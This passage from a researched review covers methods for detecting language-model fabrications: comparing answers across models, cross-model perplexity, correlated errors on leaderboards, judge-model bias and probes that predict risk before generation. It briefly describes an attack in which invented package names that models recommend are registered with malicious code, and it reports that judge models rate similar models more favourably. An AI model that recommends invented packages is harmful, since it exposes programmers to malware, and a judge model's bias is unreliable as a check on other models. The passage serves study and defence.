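Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing models worked better on tasks where the models knew more of the same things. For each task, they measured the overlap between the sets of questions the models answered correctly. If one model correctly answers questions 1 to 6 and another questions 3 to 8, they share four of the eight, an overlap of 0.5. Across tasks, the AUROC of the epistemic term rose with this overlap (a correlation of 0.72). It fell as the models became more complementary (−0.72), meaning that a perfect judge choosing among their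 answers would improve more on the best single model.

When models know different things, a model that answers correctly often disagrees with others that are wrong, as in the third row of the lighthouse table, and the score then flags the right answer. A model's disagreement with the others is a good warning only if models usually agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong.

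This correlation comes from only about ten tasks, and overlap is hard to separate from accuracy. Two models that are each right on 95% of questions must both be right on at least 90%, so an easy task has a high overlap even if the models have nothing else in common.

This score, like sampling, is less reliable on tasks with several acceptable answers. On summaries, the epistemic term alone had an average AUROC of 0.53. Hamidieh and colleagues explain the result on TruthfulQA the same way, since its questions allow varied answers. But TruthfulQA also collects common misconceptions, and models trained on similar text might well repeat the same false answer. Either cause would lower the AUROC, and the experiment did not separate them.

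The epistemic term is often a poor score by itself, even on factual questions. Its average AUROC on Natural Questions was 0.53, compared with 0.68 for within-model instability and 0.73 for the total. The epistemic term subtracts instability, which is itself a useful warning. A model that guesses five different years has a low S, which limits how large S − C can be, as the last row of the lighthouse table shows. The total is therefore the better choice for a single risk score.

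### One model's surprise at another's answer

The second model does not have to write anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had it read the question together with the first model's finished answer. In one reading pass, a model computes the probability of every token in a text given the tokens before it. If p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the second model gives to the T tokens of the answer, the cross-model perplexity is

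exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

A one-token answer with a probability of 80% has a perplexity of 1.25, and one with a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100. The same pass gives the cross-model entropy, which measures how widely the second model spreads its probability over all possible tokens, averaged over the positions in the answer.

Suppose the first model answers "1887" and a year is a single token. If the second model gives 90% to 1891, 9% to 1879 and 1% to 1887, the perplexity is 100 but the entropy is only 0.36. If it gives 10% to each of ten years, including 1887, the perplexity is 10 and the entropy is 2.30. Perplexity gives the stronger warning when the second model puts most of its probability on a different answer, and entropy does when the second model spreads its probability over many answers.

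For a one-token answer, however, the second model's probabilities for that token depend only on the question, so their entropy does not depend on what the first model wrote. High entropy then means that the question is hard for the second model, and an operator could compute the entropy before the first model answers.

Manakul and colleagues had already tried using a second model's token probabilities in this way on biographies written by GPT-3, with little success, although Gorbett and Jana believe that nobody had done so before them. The answers in Gorbett and Jana's experiments were much shorter, which leaves less room for differences in phrasing. They were usually one token on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and at most eight on TriviaQA.

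The experiments used seven models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters, in up to 15 pairs per question set, with the second model always at least as accurate as the first. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities, and in 12 of 15 pairs it was the best of the four scores compared. Llama 3's perplexity on the answers of OLMo, an open model of similar size, was on average about nine times as high when only OLMo was wrong as in the remaining cases, while OLMo's own entropy hardly differed between the two groups.

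Gorbett and Jana also tried a simpler check that usually takes more compute. The second model answers the question itself, and a program tests whether the two answers match. The next table gives mean AUROCs for model pairs whose accuracies differ by more than 5 percentage points.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own token entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
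| Semantic entropy, ten samples of the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model's answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Comparing answers was best on three of the four sets and nearly matched semantic entropy on the fourth. This check has only two outcomes, so its AUROC is the average of the share of right answers it passes and the share of wrong answers it flags. For the two hypothetical pairs in the theory section, the AUROC would be 0.84 with independent errors and 0.73 with correlated ones.

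Reading an answer takes a model much less compute than writing one when answers are long, as on GSM8K, where the models wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning, but perplexity was barely useful there. On MMLU, where perplexity did well, a single pass already shows which option the second model prefers, so comparing answers need not take more compute than measuring perplexity.

The GSM8K results have another weakness as a test of a warning, because an operator who already had the stronger model's answer would show it and discard the weaker model's. Qwen-7B answered 90% of the questions correctly, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered only 37% correctly. When a program compared their answers, Qwen's answers identified the Llama model's errors with an AUROC of 0.985.

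Asking the second model directly whether the first model's answer was correct did not work. The AUROC was 0.51 to 0.53 on MMLU and both versions of TriviaQA, and two sets of runs on GSM8K gave 0.60 and 0.46. The second models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result does not rule out using larger models as judges.

Cross-model perplexity worked better in a simple gate than the first model's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana withheld the answers with the highest scores and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all levels of coverage. On MMLU this average was about 60% with perplexity and 53% with entropy, and on GSM8K it was about 43% and 40%.

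They also used the scores to choose which questions to pass to the more accurate second model. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the models this recovered, averaged over every possible number of questions passed on. By their formula, choosing questions at random would score 0.5, although the paper gives this value as 0. On MMLU, perplexity scored 0.80 and the first model's entropy scored 0.55, close to random.

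The method failed when Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions with the source text supplied. Mistral answered 64% of the questions correctly and Qwen 65%. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the signal disappears when the second model shares the first one's gaps in knowledge or is almost equally accurate.

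The other closely matched pairs support part of that conclusion. In all five cases where the accuracies differed by 5 points or less, cross-model perplexity scored between 0.42 and 0.62, and the first model's own entropy did better. But shared ignorance is only one possible cause. Mistral's own perplexity scored just 0.30 on the same answers, and that score does not depend on what Qwen knows. Qwen also scored only 0.47 when it read OLMo's answers to this set, although it was 13 points more accurate than OLMo. Wording could explain both results, because perplexity penalises a right answer phrased in a way that the model reading it would not have chosen. Gorbett and Jana list this sensitivity among the method's limitations.

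### Which answers need a second opinion

Consulting a second model costs money and takes time, so an operator may not want to do it for every question. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) consult the second model when the first model's answers vary by an intermediate amount. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that a second model is most needed when the first model's answers hardly vary.

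Xue and colleagues began by training a small neural network on graded answers to predict the first model's errors from the pairwise similarities among ten of its samples. The network approximates the best that any score based on those similarities could do, and the best existing scores nearly matched it on SQuAD and TriviaQA. A better formula for within-model instability would therefore add little. When the network also received the similarities between the two models' answers, its AUROC rose, even when the second model was weaker. A weighted average of the within-model and between-model distances did almost as well as the network.

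To save money, Xue and colleagues use the second model only when the first model's answers don't settle the question. Their system samples ten answers from the first model and measures the average distance between them. It accepts the answer if the distance is below a lower threshold and flags it as a fabrication if the distance is above an upper one. If the distance falls between the thresholds, the system samples ten answers from the second model and decides by the distance between the two models' answers. The thresholds were tuned on graded questions and carried over well to new questions from the same set.

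The experiments covered 20 pairs made from five models on SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, consulting it on every question raised the AUROC by at most about 0.1. Consulting it on 40% to 49% of questions gave 70% of the largest gain. Getting 95% of the gain required consulting it on 72% to 87% of questions, which saves only 13% to 28% of the calls, although the paper describes this as high performance at very low cost.

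If the lower threshold is above zero and a model answers 1887 ten times out of ten, the system accepts the answer without querying another model. Hamidieh and colleagues object to this. They pooled all their tasks and sorted the answers by within-model instability. Wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones among the most consistent third, and also among the most consistent 5%. The difference shrank as instability rose. This pattern held for each of the five models and, on average, for each task.

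Part of that pattern follows from the formula. Epistemic uncertainty is S − C, and C cannot be negative, so the score cannot exceed S. When a model's answers vary widely, S is low, so right and wrong answers must both have low scores. The weaker separation there does not prove that a second model would be less useful. This limit does not affect the result for consistent answers, which shows that a second model can catch errors that sampling misses.

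The two positions also concern different questions. Suppose a model answers 500 questions consistently, 50 of them wrongly, and another 300 with intermediate variation, 150 of them wrongly. A second model disagrees with 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones in both groups. Checking the 300 would catch 120 errors and withhold 15 right answers. Checking the 500 would catch 40 errors and withhold 45 right answers. If only a few answers can be checked, it is better to check those in the intermediate group.

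But an operator who cannot run any checks can still withhold all 300 uncertain answers, 150 of which are right. The operator has no similar fallback for the 50 consistent errors, because they look like the 450 consistent answers that are right. If repeated falsehoods do the most harm, or if they make up most of the remaining errors, the calls are better used on the consistent answers. Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors persist as models grow while varying ones become rarer, which is some reason to check the consistent answers.

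The disagreement is smaller in practice than in principle, because the lower threshold in the two-stage rule can be set to zero, and the system would then check the most consistent answers as well as the intermediate ones. Tuning on the graded questions would show whether that is worthwhile. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test a rule that limits the number of calls, so their results do not show how many errors such a rule would catch for the same money.

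### A different model or a better one

A second model can help because it makes different mistakes from the first or because it makes fewer. The distinction matters most to someone who already uses the best model available and can add only weaker ones.

Diversity among the models has value of its own. Hamidieh and colleagues tried replacing the other companies' models with copies of the first model, with random noise added to the copies' internal numbers. Using these copies sometimes worked better than measuring within-model instability, but the overall improvement was smaller than with independently trained models. They say a useful group covers a range of plausible answers, and its members are about equally credible and not near copies of each other. In *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh told MIT News that the easiest way to meet these conditions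 was to use models trained by different companies, which worked better than several more complex approaches.

Weaker models can also help a stronger one. Hamidieh and colleagues compared Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters with a group of 7-to-9-billion-parameter models on TriviaQA, and the total of within-model instability and disagreement between models still beat within-model instability alone. Giving Mistral a single partner less than half its size also helped, although larger partners helped more. Xue and colleagues used the much weaker Llama-2-13B to improve the detection of Llama-3-70B's errors.

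However, giving a weaker model too much influence makes detection worse. Xue and colleagues got the best results with an intermediate number of calls when Llama-2-13B was the second model, but more calls always helped when the second model was stronger. In the other study, Llama 3.1 was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and its AUROC fell from 0.73 with within-model instability to 0.63 with the total, probably because the weaker models disagreed with many of its right answers. Zhang and colleagues also found in 2023 that the second model's answers should count for more when it is the better model and for less when it is not.

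Gorbett and Jana make the strongest claim for diversity between models. On MMLU, they found almost no correlation (0.12) between the two models' accuracy gap and the AUROC of cross-model perplexity. One of the highest AUROCs, 0.90, came from Qwen-7B reading answers from OLMo, a model of similar size. They infer that a reader with a different training history is enough for this kind of question. On TriviaQA with source text, the correlation was 0.63, so a more accurate reader helped.

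Their own data weaken the inference in two ways. The correlation of 0.12 leaves out the two pairs with almost equal accuracy, both of which scored about 0.58. Including them raises it to about 0.32, although with 15 pairs that could still be chance. More importantly, in seven comparisons, a larger related model and a larger unrelated one both read the answers of a small Qwen or Llama model. The related model's perplexity was the better predictor every time, though only slightly in one case. The highest AUROC of any pair, 0.94, came from Llama-3-8B reading the answers Llama-1B gave from memory on TriviaQA. Related models may word or format their answers in similar ways, so more of the perplexity would reflect the facts.

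A program that compares answers is less sensitive to such habits, and the comparison model's accuracy seems to matter more. On MMLU and GSM8K, comparison with the more accurate Qwen-7B always detected the small models' errors better than comparison with Llama-3-8B, whichever family the small model came from. Answer comparison also remained effective between models of similar ability. In the seven pairs whose accuracies differed by 5 to 8 points, it scored 0.74 to 0.92, while cross-model perplexity scored 0.59 to 0.82.

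These results favour comparing answers over measuring surprise when resources allow, and choosing the most accurate partner model available from another developer. Adding more partners brings diminishing returns. In tests with Mistral, Hamidieh and colleagues usually saw the largest improvement from adding a second partner.

It is uncertain whether these results carry over to the frontier models of 2026. The most capable models in these experiments were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and many of the others had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In the tests with larger Qwen and Gemma models on TriviaQA, the total still predicted errors better than within-model instability did, but both tended to predict them less well as the models grew.

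## Field measurements of repeated and shared errors

Comparing models exposes a false answer only when the models don't make the same mistake. Most experiments on such comparisons used a few models that the researchers picked. Public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard exams, cover far more. Some also publish each model's answer to every question, so researchers can count, across hundreds of models, how often models miss the same question and how often they give the same wrong answer.

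### Hundreds of models on the same exams

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on two leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions from the MMLU family of exams. Questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard have four options. Those on Hugging Face's leaderboard have three to ten, and over 80% have ten. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. That share is c in the Bayes formula for agreement between two models.

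| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Wrong answers that match, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that match more often than that | 97.5% | 100% |
| Excess over chance, as a share of the possible excess | 40% | 34% |

The last row, calculated from the others, puts the two leaderboards on one scale. For Helm, the calculation is (60 − 33)/(100 − 33). The raw figures look far apart mainly because a question with ten options has more possible wrong answers than a question with four.

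Two models that err independently can match more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts about three quarters of all wrong answers, the models will match about 60% of the time when both are wrong. The Helm average could therefore arise without any shared training text. The cause makes no difference to an operator comparing two models' answers. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of four-option questions and are both wrong on 6%. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, 2.3% of the answers they agree on are false. If they match 60% of the time, 4.0% are false. The comparison still removes more than half of the errors, but it leaves nearly twice as many as random matching would suggest.

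Some pairs matched far more often than tempting options could explain. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, the figure was 99.87%. Both were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, roughly 3,100, and they gave different answers on about four of those. Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An operator who paired them because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing from comparing their answers.

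In a regression on the Hugging Face data, having the same developer raised the matching rate by about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By these estimates, two Helm models of average accuracy from different developers match on 60% of their joint errors, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match on about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy raises the rate from 40% to 45%. Choosing a second model from another developer therefore helps, but two strong models from different developers may share more errors than two mediocre ones from the same developer.

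Errors in the answer key could exaggerate the effect of accuracy. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, those questions make up at most 5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 20% for a model that scores 90%. Two accurate models would then seem to share mistakes when both had given the right answer.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that subtracts this expected agreement. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, and calculate it as

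(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The correlated pair in the theory section agrees on 72% of questions. If the questions have four options, independent models of the same accuracy would agree on 52%, which is the 49% that both get right plus a third of the 9% that both get wrong. CAPA is then 0.20/0.48, or about 0.42. Independent models score 0, and models that agree less than expected score below 0.

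The full version uses each model's probabilities instead of its top choice. It measures how often two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one model splits its probability 49% to 51% between two options, and another splits it 51% to 49%. Their top choices differ, but their probabilities are nearly the same.

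Because CAPA uses probabilities, it depends on the models' confidence as well as their similarity. Two identical models that always give 60% to the right option and 40% to one wrong option score 0.18, while identical models that put all their probability on one option score 1. If stronger models are also more confident, CAPA could rise with capability even when the models become no more alike. Goel and colleagues checked their main results with other measures of similarity and found consistent trends, though CAPA showed them most clearly.

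They applied CAPA to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, so that companies building new models from their old ones could not explain the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both exams and within their separate subject areas. The trend was stronger among instruction-trained models. Question difficulty did not seem to be the main cause, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

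This supports the finding of Kim, Garg and colleagues but is not fully independent evidence, because Goel and colleagues took their answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and measured agreement only on multiple-choice questions. An open question, such as one about a birthday, allows far more wrong answers, so the 60% from Helm should not apply to open questions, except perhaps those that invite a popular misconception.

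### Votes and judges

A vote among three models produces a false majority when two or more of them give the same wrong answer. Suppose exactly two of the three are wrong on a four-option question. If the Helm average applies, those two match about 60% of the time and outvote the model that is right. Otherwise all three answers differ, and the system can abstain. If the two chose wrong answers at random, they would match only a third of the time. The true rate in this case is probably somewhat below 60%, because the average includes questions that nearly every model gets wrong, and those are likely to have an especially tempting wrong option.

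Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found a false majority of this kind when it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated image of a Ryanair cabin window was real. The image had spread online after reports that a passenger had nearly gone out through a broken window. The trial found 39 major errors in its first five months, but Full Fact chose claims it knew to be false, so that count doesn't show how often chatbots err on ordinary questions. Some models corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. A majority vote taken then might have produced the right answer, but the models that agreed could all have relied on the same article.

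Adding many more models may not produce independent judgements either. Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the models may have been right to agree. But the models' differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated with each other, at about 0.65. Rating a résumé is a matter of judgement, so this is weaker evidence about factual answers than the exam results.

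Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model's answers replace the answer key. Suppose a judge model is right on 80% of questions and the model under test is right on 60%. Both are wrong on 15% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The judge then accepts wrong answers on 9% of all questions and rejects right answers on 5%, so the tested model appears to be right 64% of the time. On Helm, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend checking each combination of judge and model against the correct answers.

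Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges had no answers of their own to compare. Nine judge models read free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions and decided from their own knowledge whether each was right. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model but only 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version. Across the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the judge's rating averaged 0.84. When adjusted for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

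The bias also extended to models outside the judge's own family. A judge from another company may therefore miss the confident, repeated errors on which an operator most wants an independent opinion.

### A thousand claims sent to a fact-checking service

Exam questions have published answers that models may have seen in training. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, published in May 2026, Jordanov instead used 1,000 recent claims that people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking service whose chief executive is Jordanov. Five systems labeled each claim True, Mostly True, Misleading or False. The systems were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, the same Gemini model with web search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which also searches the web. They disagreed on 672 claims.

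| Widest gap between two labels | Claims |
|---|---|
| None, all five agree | 328 |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 329 |
| Two steps, such as True and Misleading | 132 |
| Three steps, True and False | 211 |

Almost half of the 672 disagreements involve only neighbouring labels. The study summarises the whole set with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives more weight to wider gaps between labels. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.639 here, so the weighted disagreement was about 36% of the chance level. Krippendorff recommends relying on such labels only when alpha is at least 0.80, and accepts tentative conclusions from 0.667.

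These figures measure disagreement, not error rates, because nobody had established the correct label for each claim. If each claim has only one correct label, however, the figures give a minimum number of wrong labels. One system dissented on 224 claims, two on 316, and no label had a majority on 132. At most two systems can be right on a claim without a majority, so at least 224 + 2 × 316 + 3 × 132 = 1,252 of the 5,000 labels must be wrong, or about a quarter. There is no upper limit, since all five systems could be wrong on any of the 328 unanimous claims.

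A wrong label is also not necessarily a fabrication. Even people find the boundary between True and Mostly True unclear. Jordanov notes that trained annotators of AVeriTeC, a well-known set of fact-checked claims, reached a chance-adjusted agreement of only 0.619. The systems also used the scale differently. Claude Opus 4.7 chose one of the two middle labels for 45% of claims, and Gemini 3 Pro without search did so for 6%. Claude therefore chose a middle label where Gemini chose True or False on at least 39% of claims. The two disagreed on 47% of claims, so these cases account for more than four fifths of their disagreements. Some may be real disputes about the facts, but others may reflect only Claude's greater use of qualified labels.

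The systems had to choose a label even when they lacked the relevant knowledge, so the results do not show how often they would have abstained if given the option. Lenz also rewrote each submission as a neutral, testable statement before giving it to the systems. Lenz sells fact-checking, so it has an interest in showing that people should not rely on a single chatbot. However, it did not use its own verdicts in the calculations, and it published every label so that others can repeat the calculations.

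A second version followed in August 2026 with a new set of claims and a five-label scale that replaced Misleading with Mixed and Mostly False. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), also in *Beyond Benchmarks*, defined each label in the prompt and asked for a short explanation before the verdict. The five systems were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5, all with web search. Claude Fable 5 gave no usable answer to 145 claims, so the older Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it on those. Three claims still had no usable answer, which left 997 claims.

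The systems disagreed on 632 of these claims (63%), and alpha was 0.77. One system answered True and another False on 34 claims, about 3%, compared with 21% in May. Jordanov and colleagues warn against comparing the versions because the scale changed. The models, claims and prompt changed too, so the fall does not show that the models improved. Web search may have raised agreement by leading several systems to the same page. In 10 of about 5,000 runs, a system cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim, despite attempts to block the site.

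Coming from the same company did not determine which systems agreed in the second version. The highest agreement between any two was 76%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from different companies. The lowest was 49%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonar Deep Research. Each system judged each claim once, so the measured disagreement also includes cases where a system would have changed its own verdict on a second attempt.

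The systems also rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10, so a single high rating is a poor guide to whether other systems will agree. The lowest of the five ratings predicted disagreement better. On the 149 claims where it was 6 or below, two systems' verdicts differed by at least two steps 54% of the time. On the 451 claims where it was 9 or 10, this happened 3% of the time. An operator might use such ratings to decide which claims to check more closely, but without correct labels nobody can tell how many of the confident, agreed verdicts were false.

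Leading models also still differ on questions with known answers. Jordanov and colleagues cite Yang and Wang (2026), who found that top models of similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions in two hard multiple-choice exams. A second model's answer can therefore still add information, even though strong models have become more similar.

### Invented packages and references

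Computer code is a better test of open-ended fabrication than exams or labels, because a program can check whether a name exists. Programmers often use packages, pieces of shared code that they download by name from a public registry. A model asked for help with a program may recommend a package that nobody has published.

*PackMonitor* (2026) describes an attack in which somebody collects the package names that popular models invent most often and registers them with malicious code. Anyone who installs one of these packages on a model's advice then downloads that code. A name is of little use to an attacker if a model invents it only once, but it can reach many people if the model repeats it or several models share it. Sampling and comparing models are also least likely to flag these repeated or shared names. Looking up a name in the registry catches an invention more reliably than either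 method, but only until an attacker has registered it.

*PackMonitor* reports that Spracklen and colleagues put about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models and collected over a million package recommendations. According to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), both that study and one by Krishna and colleagues found that the rate at which models invented package names varied with the model, its size and the programming language. Differences in this rate limit how many invented names two models can share. If one model invents 1,000 names and another invents 100, they can share at most 100, a tenth of the first model's total.

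*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured eight models before testing any defences. With ordinary settings, an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. Across all the languages tested, one small Qwen model invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named, or 48%. The average Python rate would have been 32.3% if parts of Python's standard library, which programmers don't need to download, had been counted as inventions.

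The eight models also answered with greedy decoding, in which the system always takes the most probable next token, and 19.3% of the package names they gave were invented. A model run this way should give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so its repeated answers would agree perfectly even on invented names. The test does not show how many of those names would also recur under ordinary sampling. Recurrence under sampling would be a better sign that the model strongly favours them.

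People can also check for invented books and articles. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) tested whether a model's own answers could reveal them, by asking the model further questions about a reference it had given, such as who wrote it, and comparing the replies. Models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent author lists for invented references, but often recalled real references' authors accurately. A consistent author list from a single model was therefore evidence that the reference existed.

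An author list is a demanding test because two lists of several names are unlikely to match by chance, but it can still flag real references and pass invented ones. A model may be able to identify a real article but not its authors, and an invented title in a narrow field may lead a model to give the same prominent names every time. Several models could give those names too, so agreement between models would not rule out an invented reference. Disagreement doesn't show that a work is invented either, since three models gave different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is real.

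### Checking one AI tool with another at work

Some UK business leaders now check one AI tool's output with another, according to a survey by the research company GWI. Woollacott (2026) reported the survey in November in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. Of the leaders surveyed, 81% used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading. We can't tell from such reports how many errors cross-checking catches, because leaders don't know about the mistakes that both tools missed.

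Managers also see unstable answers without looking for them. The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List* describes a survey of 270 finance leaders for Datarails, which sells finance software. Of them, 56% said that members of their teams had received materially different outputs from the same prompt and data. This figure does not show how often outputs differed, and some of the differences could be between two acceptable analyses.

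Checking with a second tool can create a lot of work. In the August comparison by Lenz, two systems gave different labels to 24% to 51% of the claims, depending on the pair. A manager who used two of them to check similar claims would have to investigate every disagreement or ignore some of them, and would still get no warning about false claims on which both tools agreed.

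## Experiments that predict the risk from the prompt alone

Comparing answers takes time and computing power, and someone then has to look into the disagreements. A system could avoid part of that work if it could predict from the question alone that the model was likely to invent an answer. Several research groups have trained probes and other small classifiers to do this. Their predictions are clearly better than guessing, but in direct comparisons they are usually a few AUROC points worse than those of similar detectors that also use the answer.

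### Reading activations before the first token

Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token in the prompt. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and each of its vectors contains 4,096 numbers. The model computes all of these vectors before it generates the first answer token, so a pre-generation gate can use them.

The simplest probe takes one vector, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

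risk = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 0 gives a risk of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. To train the probe, researchers run the model on many questions, store the activations, and adjust w and b until the predicted risks are as close as possible to the questions' target values.

Researchers can train a probe to predict instability, such as the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers, which they can compute without knowing the correct answers. They can also train it to predict error, measured on one answer or as the share of wrong answers among several, which requires an answer key. Only training on error teaches the probe to flag fabrications that the model repeats consistently.

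### Predicting instability

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) used instability across a model's answers to train probes that can inform a decision before generation. For each training question, they had the model write one answer and stored its activations at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled it high or low. They chose the cut-off that kept the scores in each group as close as possible to that group's average. About 2,000 questions were enough to train a probe for short answers.

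They tested short answers from four models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. Probes on activations from the end of the answer distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Probes on activations from the end of the prompt did only slightly worse. The method also worked before and after generation when two 70-billion-parameter models answered in full sentences.

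These AUROCs measure how well the probes predict instability, which is easier than predicting errors. Some of the highest values may also reflect the type of question asked. The BioASQ set contains many yes-or-no questions, to which a model can give few different answers, so a probe can score well by recognising the type of question. Kossen and colleagues suspect this happened with Llama-2-7B.

Another experiment suggests that the probes also detect something beyond the form of the question. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions together with a passage in which the answer was easy to find. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy, which had mostly been near 90%, also fell, although no training prompt had included a passage. The questions had not changed, so their form cannot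 explain the fall. However, this test used activations from the end of the answer, so it is only indirect evidence about a gate that acts before generation.

Predicted semantic entropy also detects errors less well than entropy computed from real samples. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, trained two probes on activations from the prompt, one to predict entropy and one to predict whether the answer would be correct. The table gives their AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

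| Model | Entropy from samples | Entropy predicted from the prompt | Correctness predicted from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Predicting entropy instead of measuring it lowered the score by 16 points for Llama, about 7 for Qwen and almost nothing for Gemma. The correctness probe beat the entropy probe by 9 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen. For Qwen it also beat entropy measured from real samples, which take far more computing. But for a fourth model, Ministral 8B, sampling scored 0.82 and the correctness probe 0.75.

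Stable fabrications help explain the result for Qwen. Many of its answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, so semantic entropy could not rank them. The correctness probe gave the same questions a range of risk scores, which were often higher for the wrong answers. A gate that acts before generation can therefore catch some false answers that repeated sampling would miss, if it was trained to predict correctness. The evidence comes from short answers by small models, and Phillips and colleagues caution that larger models may fail differently.

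The entropy and correctness scores were only moderately correlated (0.34 to 0.54), so each contained information that the other lacked. A formula that weighted both scores generally detected errors better than entropy alone on TriviaQA and two medical question sets. This combination had a slight advantage in training, because Phillips and colleagues fitted the formula on the same questions as the correctness probe.

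### Predicting errors

In an early study of error prediction, *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B 15 kinds of task, including translation, summaries and dialogue, from over 700 datasets. Their probe, a small neural network, predicted errors from the activations for the last token of the prompt. It classified 84% of prompts correctly on average, with 96% for converting numbers and 74% for dialogue. Asking Llama whether it could answer accurately was of little use, because it nearly always answered yes.

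The 84% is probably higher than the probe would achieve in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues graded each response with three automatic comparisons. They labelled it faithful if all three were favourable and hallucinated if all three were unfavourable. This rule gives no label to responses with mixed results, which are likely to be among the hardest to predict.

In the same study, computing the risk took 0.05 seconds per prompt, while generating a response of up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds.

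Most such probes learn from a single graded answer to each question, which is a crude measure of risk. Suppose a model gives the right date for a battle in six of ten attempts and the right capital of Portugal in all ten. If its most probable answer to each question is right, both get the label "correct", although the question about the battle is much riskier.

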